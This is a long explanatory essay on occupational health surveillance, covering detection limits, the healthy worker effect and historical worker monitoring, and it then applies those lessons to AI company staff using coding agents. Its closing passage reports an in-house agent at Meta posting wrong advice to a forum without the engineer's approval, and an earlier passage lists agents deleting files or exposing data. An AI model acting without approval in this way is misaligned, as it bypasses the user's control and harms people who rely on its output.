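Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, some of whom had declared keyhole operations safe after a series of patients had no serious complications. They looked at published reports in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues stress that these limits are worst cases. A small series has a high limit because it contains little information, and the operation may be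 perfectly safe.

For a workforce of 1,000 with no cases, the upper limit on the risk is 3 in 1,000. If 10 million members of the public later had the same exposure, a risk that high would harm 30,000 of them.

If a second polymerization section had 270 workers and no angiosarcomas in 6.3 years, the rule would put the upper limit on its angiosarcoma rate at 3 cases in 1,700 person-years, nearly 15,000 times the background rate. For a disease this rare, finding no cases would be very weak evidence of safety, even though the four cases at Louisville, in a workforce of the same size, were strong evidence of danger.

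Latency weakens the evidence further. Suppose a company hires 500 people at once, keeps them all for 12 years and sees no cases of a certain cancer. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 6,000 person-years, or 0.5 per 1,000 people a year. But if the cancer takes at least ten years to appear, only the last two years, or 1,000 person-years, are informative. The limit is then 3 per 1,000 people a year, six times as high. Schulte and colleagues put the usual interval between first exposure and an occupational cancer at 5 to 50 years, most often 10 to 20.

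### The healthy worker effect

All these calculations use the general population's rate of illness as the background rate, but workers are usually healthier than the general population, because employers tend to hire people who are fit to work and people who become seriously ill tend to leave. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. They usually measure it with the standardized mortality ratio (SMR), the number of deaths in the group as a percentage of the number expected from the general population's death rates at the same ages, so 100 is average. According to the Trentino researchers, an SMR of 70 to 85 is normal for white men in a workplace without hazards.

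The size of the healthy worker effect depends on the workforce and the disease. Fox and Collier (1976), in *Low mortality rates in industrial cohort studies due to selection for work*, measured it in British men who had made PVC. *The healthy worker effect in US chemical industry workers* covers 114,683 people employed between 1960 and 2005. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* covers people who worked for an average of 26 years.

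| Workers | Cause of death | SMR |
|---|---|---|
| British PVC workers, first five years in the industry | All causes | 37 |
| | Circulatory or respiratory disease | As low as 21 |
| US chemical workers | All causes | 79 |
| | Heart disease | 81 |
| | Respiratory disease other than cancer | 70 |
| | Smoking-related cancers | 83 |
| | Other cancers | 97 |
| French nuclear workers | All causes | 64 |
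| | Cancer of the pleura, the lining around the lungs | 168 |

A low SMR can conceal a hazard. In a workforce like that of the US chemical industry, smoking-related cancers would normally have an SMR of 83. If a chemical raised the rate by 20%, the SMR would be almost exactly 100, and the workers' death rate from these cancers would look normal. Studying more people would not correct this bias, because a larger sample only reduces random error.

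The effect was strongest in the British PVC workers soon after they entered the industry, and it had almost disappeared after 15 years. This makes it hard to get an early warning from deaths among new workers. If a hazard had doubled the death rate in the first five years, the SMR would have risen from 37 to 74, still well below the average of 100. French nuclear workers showed a similar but slower change as they aged. Their SMR was 60 in follow-up through 2004 and 64 in follow-up through 2014.

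The healthy worker effect influences cancer deaths less than deaths from most other causes. *Cancer Mortality in Workers Exposed to Organochlorine Compounds* also found this in pulp and paper workers. An employer can turn away an applicant with a bad heart, but no medical examination can identify who will develop a tumour in 20 years. The effect did not hide the excess of pleural cancer in French nuclear workers, though deaths from this cancer were not associated with their radiation doses. Rare diseases with a strong link to work therefore remain visible even in a very healthy workforce.

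Selection by health only partly explains low death rates. The study of US chemical workers attributes their low SMRs mainly to differences in smoking between them and the general population. French nuclear workers may also have benefited from regular check-ups by company doctors.

### People who do not take part

Deaths leave an official record, but many other outcomes are known only if workers agree to a test. *Testicular function among carbaryl-exposed employees* (Whorton, Milby and colleagues, 1979), published two years after the discovery at Lathrop, covered men who produced carbaryl, another pesticide. The researchers used employment records to select 101 men who had worked in the carbaryl area for at least a year, but only 47 provided usable semen samples.

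The researchers found no relation between exposure and either sperm count or fathering children. A slightly higher proportion of the carbaryl workers than of an unexposed comparison population had counts below 20 million per millilitre, but chance could explain the difference. The men who took part were similar in age and employment status to those who did not, which is some reassurance, though men of the same age may differ in fertility.

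Suppose that five of the 47 men tested had abnormal counts. With 54 men untested, the total among all 101 could have been anywhere from 5 to 59. Both extremes are unlikely, but the men's reasons for refusing could still bias the results. The results will overstate the harm if men who worry about their fertility are more likely to agree to a test, and understate it if men who already know they are infertile see no point in one.

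Low participation does not always distort a study. A Danish project invited 5,697 young men to help study how influences before birth affect semen quality. *Selection bias in a male offspring cohort investigating fecundity* (2023) concluded that the risk of bias was limited, even though few men took part. Such a check requires information on the men who stayed away. Halperin and Frazier distinguish a screening programme, which tests whoever comes forward, from a screening survey, which draws a sample and actively seeks a high response. Only the survey can accurately describe the whole workforce.

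The choice of test also affected the answer for carbaryl. *Sperm shape abnormalities in carbaryl-exposed employees* (Wyrobek, Watchmaker and colleagues, 1981) compared 50 exposed men with 34 newly hired workers. Sperm counts did not differ clearly, but the exposed men had a higher proportion of misshapen sperm heads (p < 0.005). The researchers did not confidently attribute this to carbaryl, because the abnormalities did not increase with exposure and, for reasons nobody could explain, were mainly in current workers with less than about six years in the job.

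Even if everyone takes part, a workforce does not represent the public. It contains no young children, few people past retirement age and few who are seriously ill. A substance that harms only developing children cannot produce a case among adult workers, however large the study. People also vary in susceptibility, and the ILO Encyclopaedia suggests that this variation may be especially important at the low doses of carcinogens that the public usually receives. The upper limit from the rule of three therefore applies only to people who resemble the workers in the study.

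### False reassurance and false alarm

Some of these problems tend to hide real hazards, while others make harmless workplaces look dangerous.

| Problem | Usual result | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few workers or years | False reassurance | Combining plants, longer follow-up |
| Follow-up shorter than the latency | False reassurance | Analysing only the years after the latency has passed |
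| Healthy worker effect | False reassurance | Comparison with other workers |
| Mixing up exposed and unexposed workers | Usually false reassurance | Better exposure records |
| Losing track of people who leave | Usually false reassurance | Searching death and cancer registries |
| Choosing the group and period after seeing the cases | Usually false alarm | Testing the suspicion on new cases |
| Looking at many workplaces or diseases | False alarm | A stricter test, repetition elsewhere |
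| Low participation | Either | Information on those who refuse |
| Differences in smoking | Either | Smoking histories, comparison with similar workers |

A good comparison group resembles the exposed workers in everything except the exposure. *Reanalysis of updated mortality among vinyl and polyvinyl chloride workers* (Gennaro, Ceppi and colleagues, 2008) studied 1,658 men at a plant in Porto Marghera, Italy. It compared manual workers with technicians and clerks, who had had little or no exposure to vinyl chloride. The manual workers had significantly higher all-cause mortality. Both groups had been fit enough to get a job, so the comparison removed much of the healthy worker effect. But clerks and manual workers tend to differ in income and smoking, which could account for part of the gap.

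A poor comparison can produce a false alarm. CDC described a plant at a petroleum refinery where a company survey had found that 17% of the pregnancies of workers' wives ended in miscarriage, compared with 8% before the men began working there (p = 0.07). But the women had been younger during the earlier pregnancies, and the risk of miscarriage rises with age. At the union's request, NIOSH examined semen from 42 of the 62 eligible men. According to *Sperm as an indicator of reproductive risk*, the results were most consistent with no harm to reproduction through the men's sperm.

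Investigators can also check whether illness increases with exposure, as infertility did among the DBCP workers at Lathrop. Such a gradient is hard to attribute to chance or to the general good health of the workforce. Investigators also have less need for a perfect outside comparison group, because they can compare workers with high exposure to those with low exposure.

Finding no gradient is less informative. Poor exposure records can flatten a real gradient, because investigators then put some heavily exposed workers in the low-exposure group and some lightly exposed workers in the high-exposure group. A gradient can even reverse if sick workers leave. Only people who stay well enough to work can build up decades of exposure, so the most exposed group may also be the toughest. The Trentino researchers gave this explanation for their finding that deaths from all causes fell as exposure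 rose.

Investigators need to follow people after they leave the job. Fox and Collier looked at men who were still alive 15 years after entering the British PVC industry. Those who had left had a standardized mortality ratio about 50% higher than those who had stayed, and the gap was widest for men aged 25 to 44 and for lung cancer and respiratory disease. Vinyl chloride may not have caused these deaths, since many men may have left because they were already ill. But a study limited to current employees would have excluded the group with the higher death rate.

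Following workers after they leave a workplace requires a list of everyone who has worked there, with dates and departments. Schulte and colleagues found that many employers could not even say how many people had worked for them.

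## Has a workforce been watched on purpose before any harm was known?

Scientists and officials in the United States have several times set out to monitor workers before any harm was known. These workers included the men who processed plutonium for the first atomic bombs and people who worked with recombinant DNA or engineered nanomaterials. At the Louisville vinyl chloride plant, by contrast, screening began only after four men had died.

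### Plutonium workers at Los Alamos

In 1944 and 1945 a group of young men at Los Alamos, New Mexico, purified plutonium and turned it into metal. Glenn Seaborg, who had discovered plutonium, recognized early in 1944 that its radioactivity resembled that of radium, which had caused bone cancer in dial painters. He sent about 10 milligrams of the first half gram produced to a laboratory for biological experiments. The similarity to radium gave researchers a reason to look for bone cancer before plutonium had made anyone ill.

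*A Twenty-Seven Year Study of Selected Los Alamos Plutonium Workers* (Hempelmann, Richmond and Voelz, 1973) reports that the men it followed learned what was then known of the danger and signed a promise to follow the safety rules. At first the laboratory had no portable instrument that could detect plutonium. At the end of each working day, staff wiped inside the men's nostrils with damp filter paper and measured its radioactivity. A high reading led to questions about whether the man had inhaled plutonium or broken a rule.

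From March 1945 the laboratory also tested urine. A man carrying one microgram of plutonium, the most that experts then considered safe, would excrete only about 50 trillionths of a gram a day. The first results suggested that the men had many times the permitted amount in their bodies, but the readings fell sharply when staff found a way to keep stray plutonium out of the samples.

To help protect the workers by working out how much plutonium each man carried, researchers also needed to know what fraction of it the body excretes. Beginning in 1945, doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to find out. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that almost none of the patients appeared to have been told what the injections were for.

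Most of the men left Los Alamos after the war. Louis Hempelmann, who had run the laboratory's medical service, and the biochemist Wright Langham kept track of those with the highest exposures. Regular examinations began in 1953, with blood and urine tests and X-rays of the skull, chest, pelvis, limbs and teeth. The men's own doctors later took over the examinations, until the men began travelling back to Los Alamos for them in the early 1970s. Cold War Patriots, an organisation for former nuclear weapons workers, lists five published reports on the group, the last in 1997.

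On early X-rays, the men seemed to have too many bone islands (small dense spots in the bone), but a comparison with other men of the same age showed that the number was normal. In 1956 the researchers cut back on X-rays and began examining the men every five years instead of every two. In the early 1970s they found abnormal cells in samples from several men's airways but could not say what the cells meant.

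*Fifty years of plutonium exposure to the Manhattan Project plutonium workers* (1997) reports that seven of the 26 men studied had died by the end of 1994. The death rates of white men in the general population would have predicted 16 deaths, which gives a standardized mortality ratio of 43. The ratio rose to 77 when the men were compared with 876 Los Alamos workers who had not been exposed to plutonium, so much of the apparent advantage was the healthy worker effect. Seven deaths are also too few to rule out a moderate hazard, because by a Poisson calculation they are compatible with a death rate up to about 60% higher than that of the unexposed workers.

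One of the seven died in 1990 of a bone cancer that began in the sacrum, at the base of the spine. About one American in 100,000 develops bone cancer each year, so the chance of at least one case among 26 men in 45 years was roughly 1%. Seaborg had feared bone cancer from the start, so researchers had not singled it out afterwards as the most unusual of many diseases.

Other evidence suggests that the tumour was a coincidence. *A 42-y medical follow-up of Manhattan Project plutonium workers* (1991) estimated that the man had carried less plutonium than current guidelines allowed. George Voelz, a physician who helped run the study for decades, said in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. George Voelz, M.D.* (1995) that the number of bone tumours among all the Los Alamos workers exposed to plutonium was well within what would be expected. He still reserved judgment, because if plutonium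 had caused this tumour, experts might have underestimated the risk "a bit". The group of 26 was too small for researchers to tell whether it had.

It was also hard to estimate how much plutonium each man carried. The highest estimate for any of them was about 0.08 microcuries in 1953, 0.42 in 1972, and 0.086 in the 42-year follow-up. Plutonium stays in the body for decades, so most of this change must have come from revised methods of estimating it.

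Larger studies had more statistical power but relied on records not designed for research. In *Mortality Study of Los Alamos Workers with Higher Exposures to Plutonium*, Voelz, Wilkinson and colleagues traced through 1980 all 224 white male workers with the largest plutonium deposits. Voelz and others later assembled records on more than 25,000 employees, some of which took over ten years to compile. In the early days, a worker might sign for a radiation badge as "J. Martinez" one day and "G. Martinez" the next.

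The programme ran on little money. Voelz recalled that the only help it ever received was the men's travel costs, and that staff fitted the work around their other duties. Hempelmann and colleagues state that the US Atomic Energy Commission financed the examinations from 1953. Both accounts could be true if the commission paid for tests but not for staff time. The last examinations took place in 1991 and 1992, and by 1994 there was no money for the next round. Voelz expected more than three-quarters of the plutonium workers in the larger group to be dead by 2003, so the funding ran out as the most informative years were beginning.

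Other researchers eventually resumed the larger study. In 2022 John Boice and colleagues published an analysis of deaths through 2017 among about 26,000 people who had worked at Los Alamos.

### Workers with recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, for example by putting the human gene for insulin into a bacterium. In the 1970s, some of the scientists who developed the technique worried that an altered microbe might infect people or spread outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) emphasises that the risks were still hypothetical at the time.

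The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment meant equipment and working practices that kept microbes inside the laboratory, and biological containment meant using strains unlikely to survive if they escaped.

Companies were soon preparing to grow such bacteria on an industrial scale. *NIOSH Testimony on Recombinant DNA* (Robbins, 1980) pointed out that technicians, maintenance staff and cleaners might be exposed as well as scientists. It also warned that the absence of illness so far did not prove the work was safe, because many occupational diseases take a long time to appear. NIOSH wanted to study factories as they started production, so that investigators could record exposures from the beginning.

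In 1982, a joint CDC and NIOSH working group reported on medical surveillance of biotechnology workers. NIOSH also visited six companies, and *Industrial hygiene characterization of commercial applications of genetic engineering and biotechnology* (1983) found that five regularly tested their safety cabinets and four had guidelines for safe work. These visits checked precautions and could not show whether any workers had been harmed.

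The NIH guidelines suggested monitoring the health of workers who handled the more dangerous microbes. At biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest, employers should record which agents each person handled, investigate relevant illnesses and store a series of blood serum samples, according to the National Academies. *Legal Requirements for Medical Surveillance*, a University of Cincinnati training document, treats a stored baseline sample as a requirement for such work.

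A baseline sample is useful because nobody has to decide in advance what to test it for. Suppose a technician falls ill five years after starting work, and doctors suspect a microbe from the laboratory. If her current blood contains antibodies against it and the sample frozen when she was hired does not, she became infected after she was hired. Without the earlier sample, doctors could not tell whether she had been infected before then.

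Regulators were less willing to require surveillance throughout the industry. In April 1985 OSHA said that biotechnology needed no new rules, partly because the law already required employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards". NIOSH's director, Millar (1985), replied in *NIOSH Comments on OSHA Guidelines on Biotechnology* that the industry's potential hazards were not recognized. Nobody knew, for instance, whether workers would become allergic to the proteins the microbes produced. Millar asked for ongoing medical surveillance and better ways to measure microbes in the air.

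He also accepted that OSHA could not set a standard without data showing a risk. The duty to protect workers applied to recognized hazards, and a new standard required evidence of harm, but the industry was unlikely to find that evidence without surveillance.

By the mid-1980s researchers had made millions of recombinant DNA clones and nobody had demonstrated a hazard, perhaps partly because of the containment rules. But NIOSH was still asking for systematic surveillance in 1985, so the good record rested largely on nobody having reported a problem. People would probably have noticed an obvious epidemic, but they might have missed a modest rise in allergies or a cancer that takes years to appear.

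### Workers with engineered nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials are substances manufactured to have at least one dimension between about 1 and 100 nanometres. Carbon nanotubes caused particular concern because some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres, and they had inflamed and scarred the lungs of laboratory animals. There were no known cases of disease in workers.

In February 2009, NIOSH published interim guidance on medical screening for workers who might have been exposed to nanomaterials. The agency found too little evidence to recommend specific tests for healthy workers. Nanomaterials are many different substances with little in common except size, so a test suited to one might be useless for another. NIOSH advised employers to control exposure, keep track of where they used the materials, and continue any screening that already applied to the same substance in its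 ordinary form.

Paul Schulte, Douglas Trout and other NIOSH scientists also discussed setting up exposure registries. An exposure registry lists people who have worked with a substance, whether or not they are ill, and records their employers, jobs, dates and any measurements. If researchers later discovered a hazard, officials could find and warn the people on the list, and epidemiologists would have a group to study. But many nanomaterial companies were small, their staff changed jobs, and someone would have to decide how much contact counted as exposure.

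In 2013 NIOSH recommended medical surveillance, including lung function tests and a baseline chest X-ray, for workers exposed to carbon nanotubes and nanofibres above a new limit of one microgram per cubic metre of air. It based the recommendation mainly on evidence from animals, before anyone had confirmed harm in people.

NIOSH researchers later studied 108 workers at 12 American sites and reported in 2018 that exposure was associated with some biological markers in blood and sputum. They examined each worker only once, so they could not say whether those markers would lead to disease. France set up a registry called EpiNano in the 2010s, but the United States never created a national one.

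### Choosing what to measure

In all three cases, the people in charge began with the most similar known hazard. Radium suggested bone cancer, known microbes suggested infection, and asbestos suggested lung disease. This is a sensible way to start, but the comparison may be wrong. The Los Alamos researchers watched the men's bones closely, although most of them had inhaled plutonium, which also put their lungs at risk.

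Investigators have also tried methods that depend less on guessing the right disease.

| Method | What it can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure registry | Identify people to study or warn if someone later suspects a hazard | Any harm, until someone looks for it |
| Stored blood or tissue | Allow tests that nobody had thought of, or invented, at the time | Harm that leaves no trace in the sample |
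| Broad examinations and questionnaires | Pick up complaints that nobody predicted | Mild harm, and illness that appears after the programme ends |
| Death records | Reveal fatal diseases in large groups over many years | Illness that does not kill |

A case register lists only people who are already ill, while an exposure registry also includes people who are well, so researchers can calculate how often illness occurs. NIOSH kept case registers for angiosarcoma in vinyl chloride workers and for beryllium disease. Halperin and Frazier noted that both were passive and therefore likely to miss cases.

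Asking workers about their health is cheap and can be done without a theory of what might be harming them. According to a CDC biosafety symposium published on OhASIS, the agency's health and safety website, a careful history is the principal tool of an occupational health service. The person taking it should know the workplace in detail, because symptoms that seem trivial in a clinic may make sense to someone who knows what the patient handled that week. However, workers can report only what they notice, and the men at Lathrop felt well while DBCP was making them sterile.

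More laboratory tests do not always improve monitoring. Nurses and pharmacists who handle chemotherapy drugs may be exposed to dozens of toxic substances, and their blood results vary for reasons unrelated to the drugs. *NIOSH: No lab tests in chemo monitoring* reports that NIOSH advised hospitals to monitor these staff but said periodic blood and urine tests were unnecessary.

Looking for many diseases at once also produces chance findings. In the large Los Alamos study, deaths from brain cancer, oesophageal cancer and Hodgkin's disease rose with external radiation dose to a statistically significant degree. Voelz doubted that radiation was the cause, because other studies had not found the same pattern and chemicals might have been involved. His doubts were reasonable, but only a study of other workers could settle the question.

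Some newer programmes combine several of these methods. *Follow-up of the manganese-exposed workers healthy cohort (MEWHC) and biobank management* describes a Chinese study in which researchers estimated workers' cumulative exposure to manganese, gave them questionnaires and health examinations, and took blood every two years, storing it at −80 °C. Researchers already knew that manganese damages the nervous system, but the frozen samples also let them investigate effects they did not have in mind when the study began.

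Halperin and Frazier would probably have objected to an open-ended battery of tests. One of their principles is that screening should target the specific risks of a job, which is impossible if nobody knows those risks. The principle makes most sense for tests that could lead to treatment or surgery. It is a weaker objection to keeping a list of names or a frozen sample, since neither would lead a healthy person to think something may be wrong.

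### Does watching turn workers into test subjects?

Workers in such a programme bear the risk, while much of the benefit may go to people exposed later. Critics also fear that employers or governments will use a study as an excuse to delay reducing exposure when the evidence already justifies it.

In 1950 the US Public Health Service began studying uranium miners on the Colorado Plateau, before any harm to them was known. The researchers had good reason to expect lung cancer. Physicians had known about the disease in the mines at Schneeberg for 70 years, and measurements in American mines showed high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. To gain access, the researchers agreed not to warn the miners of the danger. Better ventilation would have reduced exposure, but the federal government did not set an enforceable limit until 1967, when the study had already found an excess of lung cancer.

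Defenders of surveillance reply that people will be exposed whether or not anyone watches them, and that unobserved harm is worse. Studies in rats had shown that DBCP was dangerous, for example, yet nobody checked the men who worked with it, and they were exposed for years before they discovered the damage themselves. Monitoring would not have made them test subjects any more than their employer already had, and it could have spared many of them permanent sterility.

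This reply is convincing only when observation is added to the precautions that existing evidence already justifies. By 1950 the evidence was strong enough to justify ventilating the uranium mines, so waiting for American deaths was indefensible. In biotechnology, regulators had no demonstrated harm to act on, and NIOSH proposed surveillance alongside containment. Los Alamos is harder to judge. The laboratory knew that its precautions were inadequate but accepted the risk because of the war.

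Voelz called the plutonium programme "an observational study rather than a research project", and said it arose from the doctors' concern for the men. He recalled that the men were proud of their work and cooperated readily. The man with bone cancer refused to claim compensation when Voelz asked him about it. He was grateful to Los Alamos, because nearly everyone in the Army unit he had left behind was killed in the Battle of the Bulge.

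Their goodwill deserves weight, although it was reported by a doctor who helped run the study, long after the exposure. Drafted soldiers could not easily have turned down the work in 1944, however well the laboratory explained the hazards.

### Consent, results, privacy and pay

US rules for federally supported research normally require participants' informed consent, but they do not cover public health surveillance by a government agency. Such a programme can therefore collect much the same information as a study, with fewer formal protections. Workers are also less free to refuse when their employer asks for consent, since they may fear that refusing will count against them.

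Even a willing participant may have different aims from the researchers. In the 1970s, many of the Los Alamos men agreed to donate tissue after death to the US Transuranium Registry, which studied where plutonium settles in the body. The registry also received tissue from a worker at the Rocky Flats weapons plant who had died with a brain tumour. His compensation claim concerned the tumour, but the laboratory had never measured plutonium in his brain.

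A medical school had taken the brain tissue to study the effects of his radiation treatment, and by the time of the claim only a tiny sample remained. Voelz explained that the brain was of little value to the registry, because the lungs, liver and bones hold about 90% of the body's plutonium. But the brain was the organ that mattered most to the family. A consent form listing which organs would be tested, and for whose benefit, could have prevented some of the misunderstanding.

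Workers also need to be told what a study has found. In the late 1970s federal agencies had the names of workers exposed to carcinogens, but in most cases could not inform them or arrange medical advice. In the early 1980s NIOSH tried individually notifying former workers from a chemical plant in Augusta, Georgia, who had been exposed to a substance that causes bladder cancer. A bill to require such notification nationally passed the House of Representatives in 1987 but failed in the Senate in 1988.

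Halperin and Frazier add that whoever runs a screening programme should state its purpose and decide in advance which results will trigger action. This makes it harder for an employer to explain away an awkward finding. They also call for counselling when a disease has no treatment, and say that employers should not reduce the number of cases by dismissing workers with abnormal results.

The risk of dismissal makes privacy essential. When Halperin and Frazier wrote, a few large companies had already used genetic tests on workers, and critics warned that employers might exclude people who seemed vulnerable instead of making the job safer. A 2008 federal law prohibits employers from using genetic information in hiring, firing or promotion decisions. OSHA's 2016 silica rules similarly limit employers' access to medical results. The worker receives the full report, but unless the worker agrees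 to share it, the employer learns little more than that the examination took place and whether the worker can safely use a respirator.

If workers can lose wages over a high reading, they have a reason to avoid the test or tamper with the result. OSHA's 1978 lead standard therefore requires employers to move workers with too much lead in their blood away from exposure and maintain their earnings, seniority and benefits for up to 18 months. A federal appeals court upheld this requirement in 1980.

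These legal protections mostly apply to hazards that regulators have already identified. *Medical Surveillance*, a guide by the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine, lists arsenic, asbestos, benzene, lead and silica among the substances for which OSHA requires surveillance. Where there is no specific standard, employers have only the general duty to remove recognized hazards. A worker in a programme for an unknown hazard would usually have to rely on the employer's promise, or a union contract, to keep their pay if they were moved to another job because of a result.

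## What are AI company staff exposed to, and which problems did they notice first?

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company, often before release. It exposes staff to agent hazards, which are the ways an AI agent can harm its user, the systems it works on, or third parties.

Harm to the user is the closest of these to an occupational disease. An engineer who lets an agent write code may lose the ability to write or check it. Someone who supervises several agents may get more output than they can follow, and after watching an agent succeed many times, a user may stop checking its work. These effects can build up with use, and the people affected are well placed to complain about at least some of them.

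Harm to systems and third parties is harder for staff to notice. An agent may delete files, expose private data or break into another organisation's computers without the knowledge of the employee who set the task. That employee is at most a witness to the harm, and some tests have no such witness because the agents run without a staff user.

### How heavily staff use agents

The most detailed measures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

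| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily work in which staff used Claude, by their own estimate | 28% (a year before) | 59% |
| Gain in productivity, by their own estimate | 20% (a year before) | 50% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per transcript | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 |
| Human messages, average per transcript | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 |
| Transcripts that involved building new features | 14.3% (February 2025) | 36.9% |

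More than half of staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and many described checking Claude's output closely, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences. People who check this much have a good chance of noticing errors. But the transcripts show the agent doing more between human messages, which leaves users fewer natural points to check its work.

These figures are more than a year old, and Anthropic warned at the time that newer models might already have changed the pattern. Staff probably delegate more now. The study also provides little evidence about early exposure, since customers could use the same models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. These employees were potentially informative because of how much they used the agent.

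### What Anthropic's staff noticed

Some engineers feared that their skills were fading. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand used to involve reading documents and code unrelated to the fault, which taught them how the whole system worked. Claude went straight to the problem, so they learned much less this way. Another engineer could still recall the details of older tools instantly but had to ask the AI about newer ones.

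Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the problem that supervising a coding agent takes the skills that heavy use of the agent may erode. One engineer worried less about the loss of skill itself than about becoming unable to use AI safely for work that mattered. The user's loss of skill would then also endanger everyone who depends on their checks.

Others were unconcerned. One accepted that their skills were declining but thought they could recover them if necessary, and another did not expect programming ever to go back to how it was. Some practised without AI to maintain their skills. A senior engineer thought the risk was greater for people early in their careers, who had not already learned to program without AI.

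Staff also described a form of overload. Most people saved time, but some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude because they had to clean up its code and work to understand code they had not written. Some engineers constantly had several copies of Claude running. The survey did not measure stress or fatigue, so it cannot show whether this workload harmed anyone.

Trust in Claude tended to grow with use. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which he had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed on his daily commute, trusting that it had compared the options. Trusting Claude may be justified most of the time, but a security engineer described a clever proposal from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would have recognised.

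Employees who consult each other less may also have fewer chances to discover that they share a problem. The men at Lathrop discovered their infertility by talking over lunch. AI company employees now took many questions to Claude that they would once have asked a colleague, and some senior staff missed hearing from junior ones, although about half reported no change in how they worked with their team.

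The study had no comparison group and did not test anyone's skills, so these are worries rather than measured harms. The sample may also overrepresent employees with strong opinions about Claude, who may have been more likely to answer. Of the participants, 68 responded to messages in the company's chat channels, and another 64 came from the 207 people the researchers contacted directly, a response rate of 31%.

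Responses were not anonymous, which may have discouraged employees from criticising their employer's product. Their complaints are therefore somewhat more credible, and their reported productivity gains less so. People can also make honest mistakes about such gains. Anthropic cites work by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

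### Does AI assistance reduce skill?

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of the worry in a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python software library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI chat assistant, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

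The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 it states. The gap was still sizeable, at about 0.74 standard deviations, and chance would seldom produce one so large (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily have been chance (p = 0.39).

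Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to find faults in an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the programmers without AI learned by making mistakes. Those programmers made a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved the concepts in the quiz.

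How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time, minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
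| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, so the table cannot show that asking for explanations protects skill.

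The trial lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expected a greater loss of learning with agents, which leave even less for the user to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic fragments, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

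The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone later had to extend their program without the agent, those who had used it scored slightly higher, but only because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for that, the students who had used the agent scored lower.

With the agent, novices produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well. A manager who looked only at the finished work would have missed the problem. The students noticed that they understood less but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A survey that asked about understanding could have detected the harm, while figures on the agent's popularity would have suggested that it was helping.

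Both experiments measured what people learned or understood over an hour or so. Anthropic's staff were worried about losing skills over years, which neither study tested. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes a little closer by comparing how well participants solved logic puzzles alone before and after a period when they could ask for simulated AI help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, although people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

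AI company staff may also be less vulnerable than other programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that appeared to rely on AI was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

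AI companies also hire selectively, so their staff could show little harm from a tool that holds back less experienced people, which would resemble the healthy worker effect. But the Codeforces study is observational, and contest programming is a narrow part of an engineer's job.

Logs of staff use would not be enough to answer this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such logs are far better evidence of people applying skills they already have than of people acquiring new ones. Anthropic's transcripts can show that an engineer completed a harder task in August than in February, but not whether the engineer could have done it alone. Finding that out would require a test without AI, which can be hard to run. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

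### Misplaced trust at Meta

Engineers may check less when they work with AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported reading documentation and reviewing other developers' code less often with AI than without it. The researchers link the drop in code review to greater trust in AI-generated code than in human-written code. The ratings alone cannot establish this, since engineers might also review less because they have less time.

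At Meta in March 2026, misplaced trust in an agent caused a problem well beyond the person who trusted it. Futurism, drawing on reports by The Information and The Verge, reports that a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed the advice, which was wrong.

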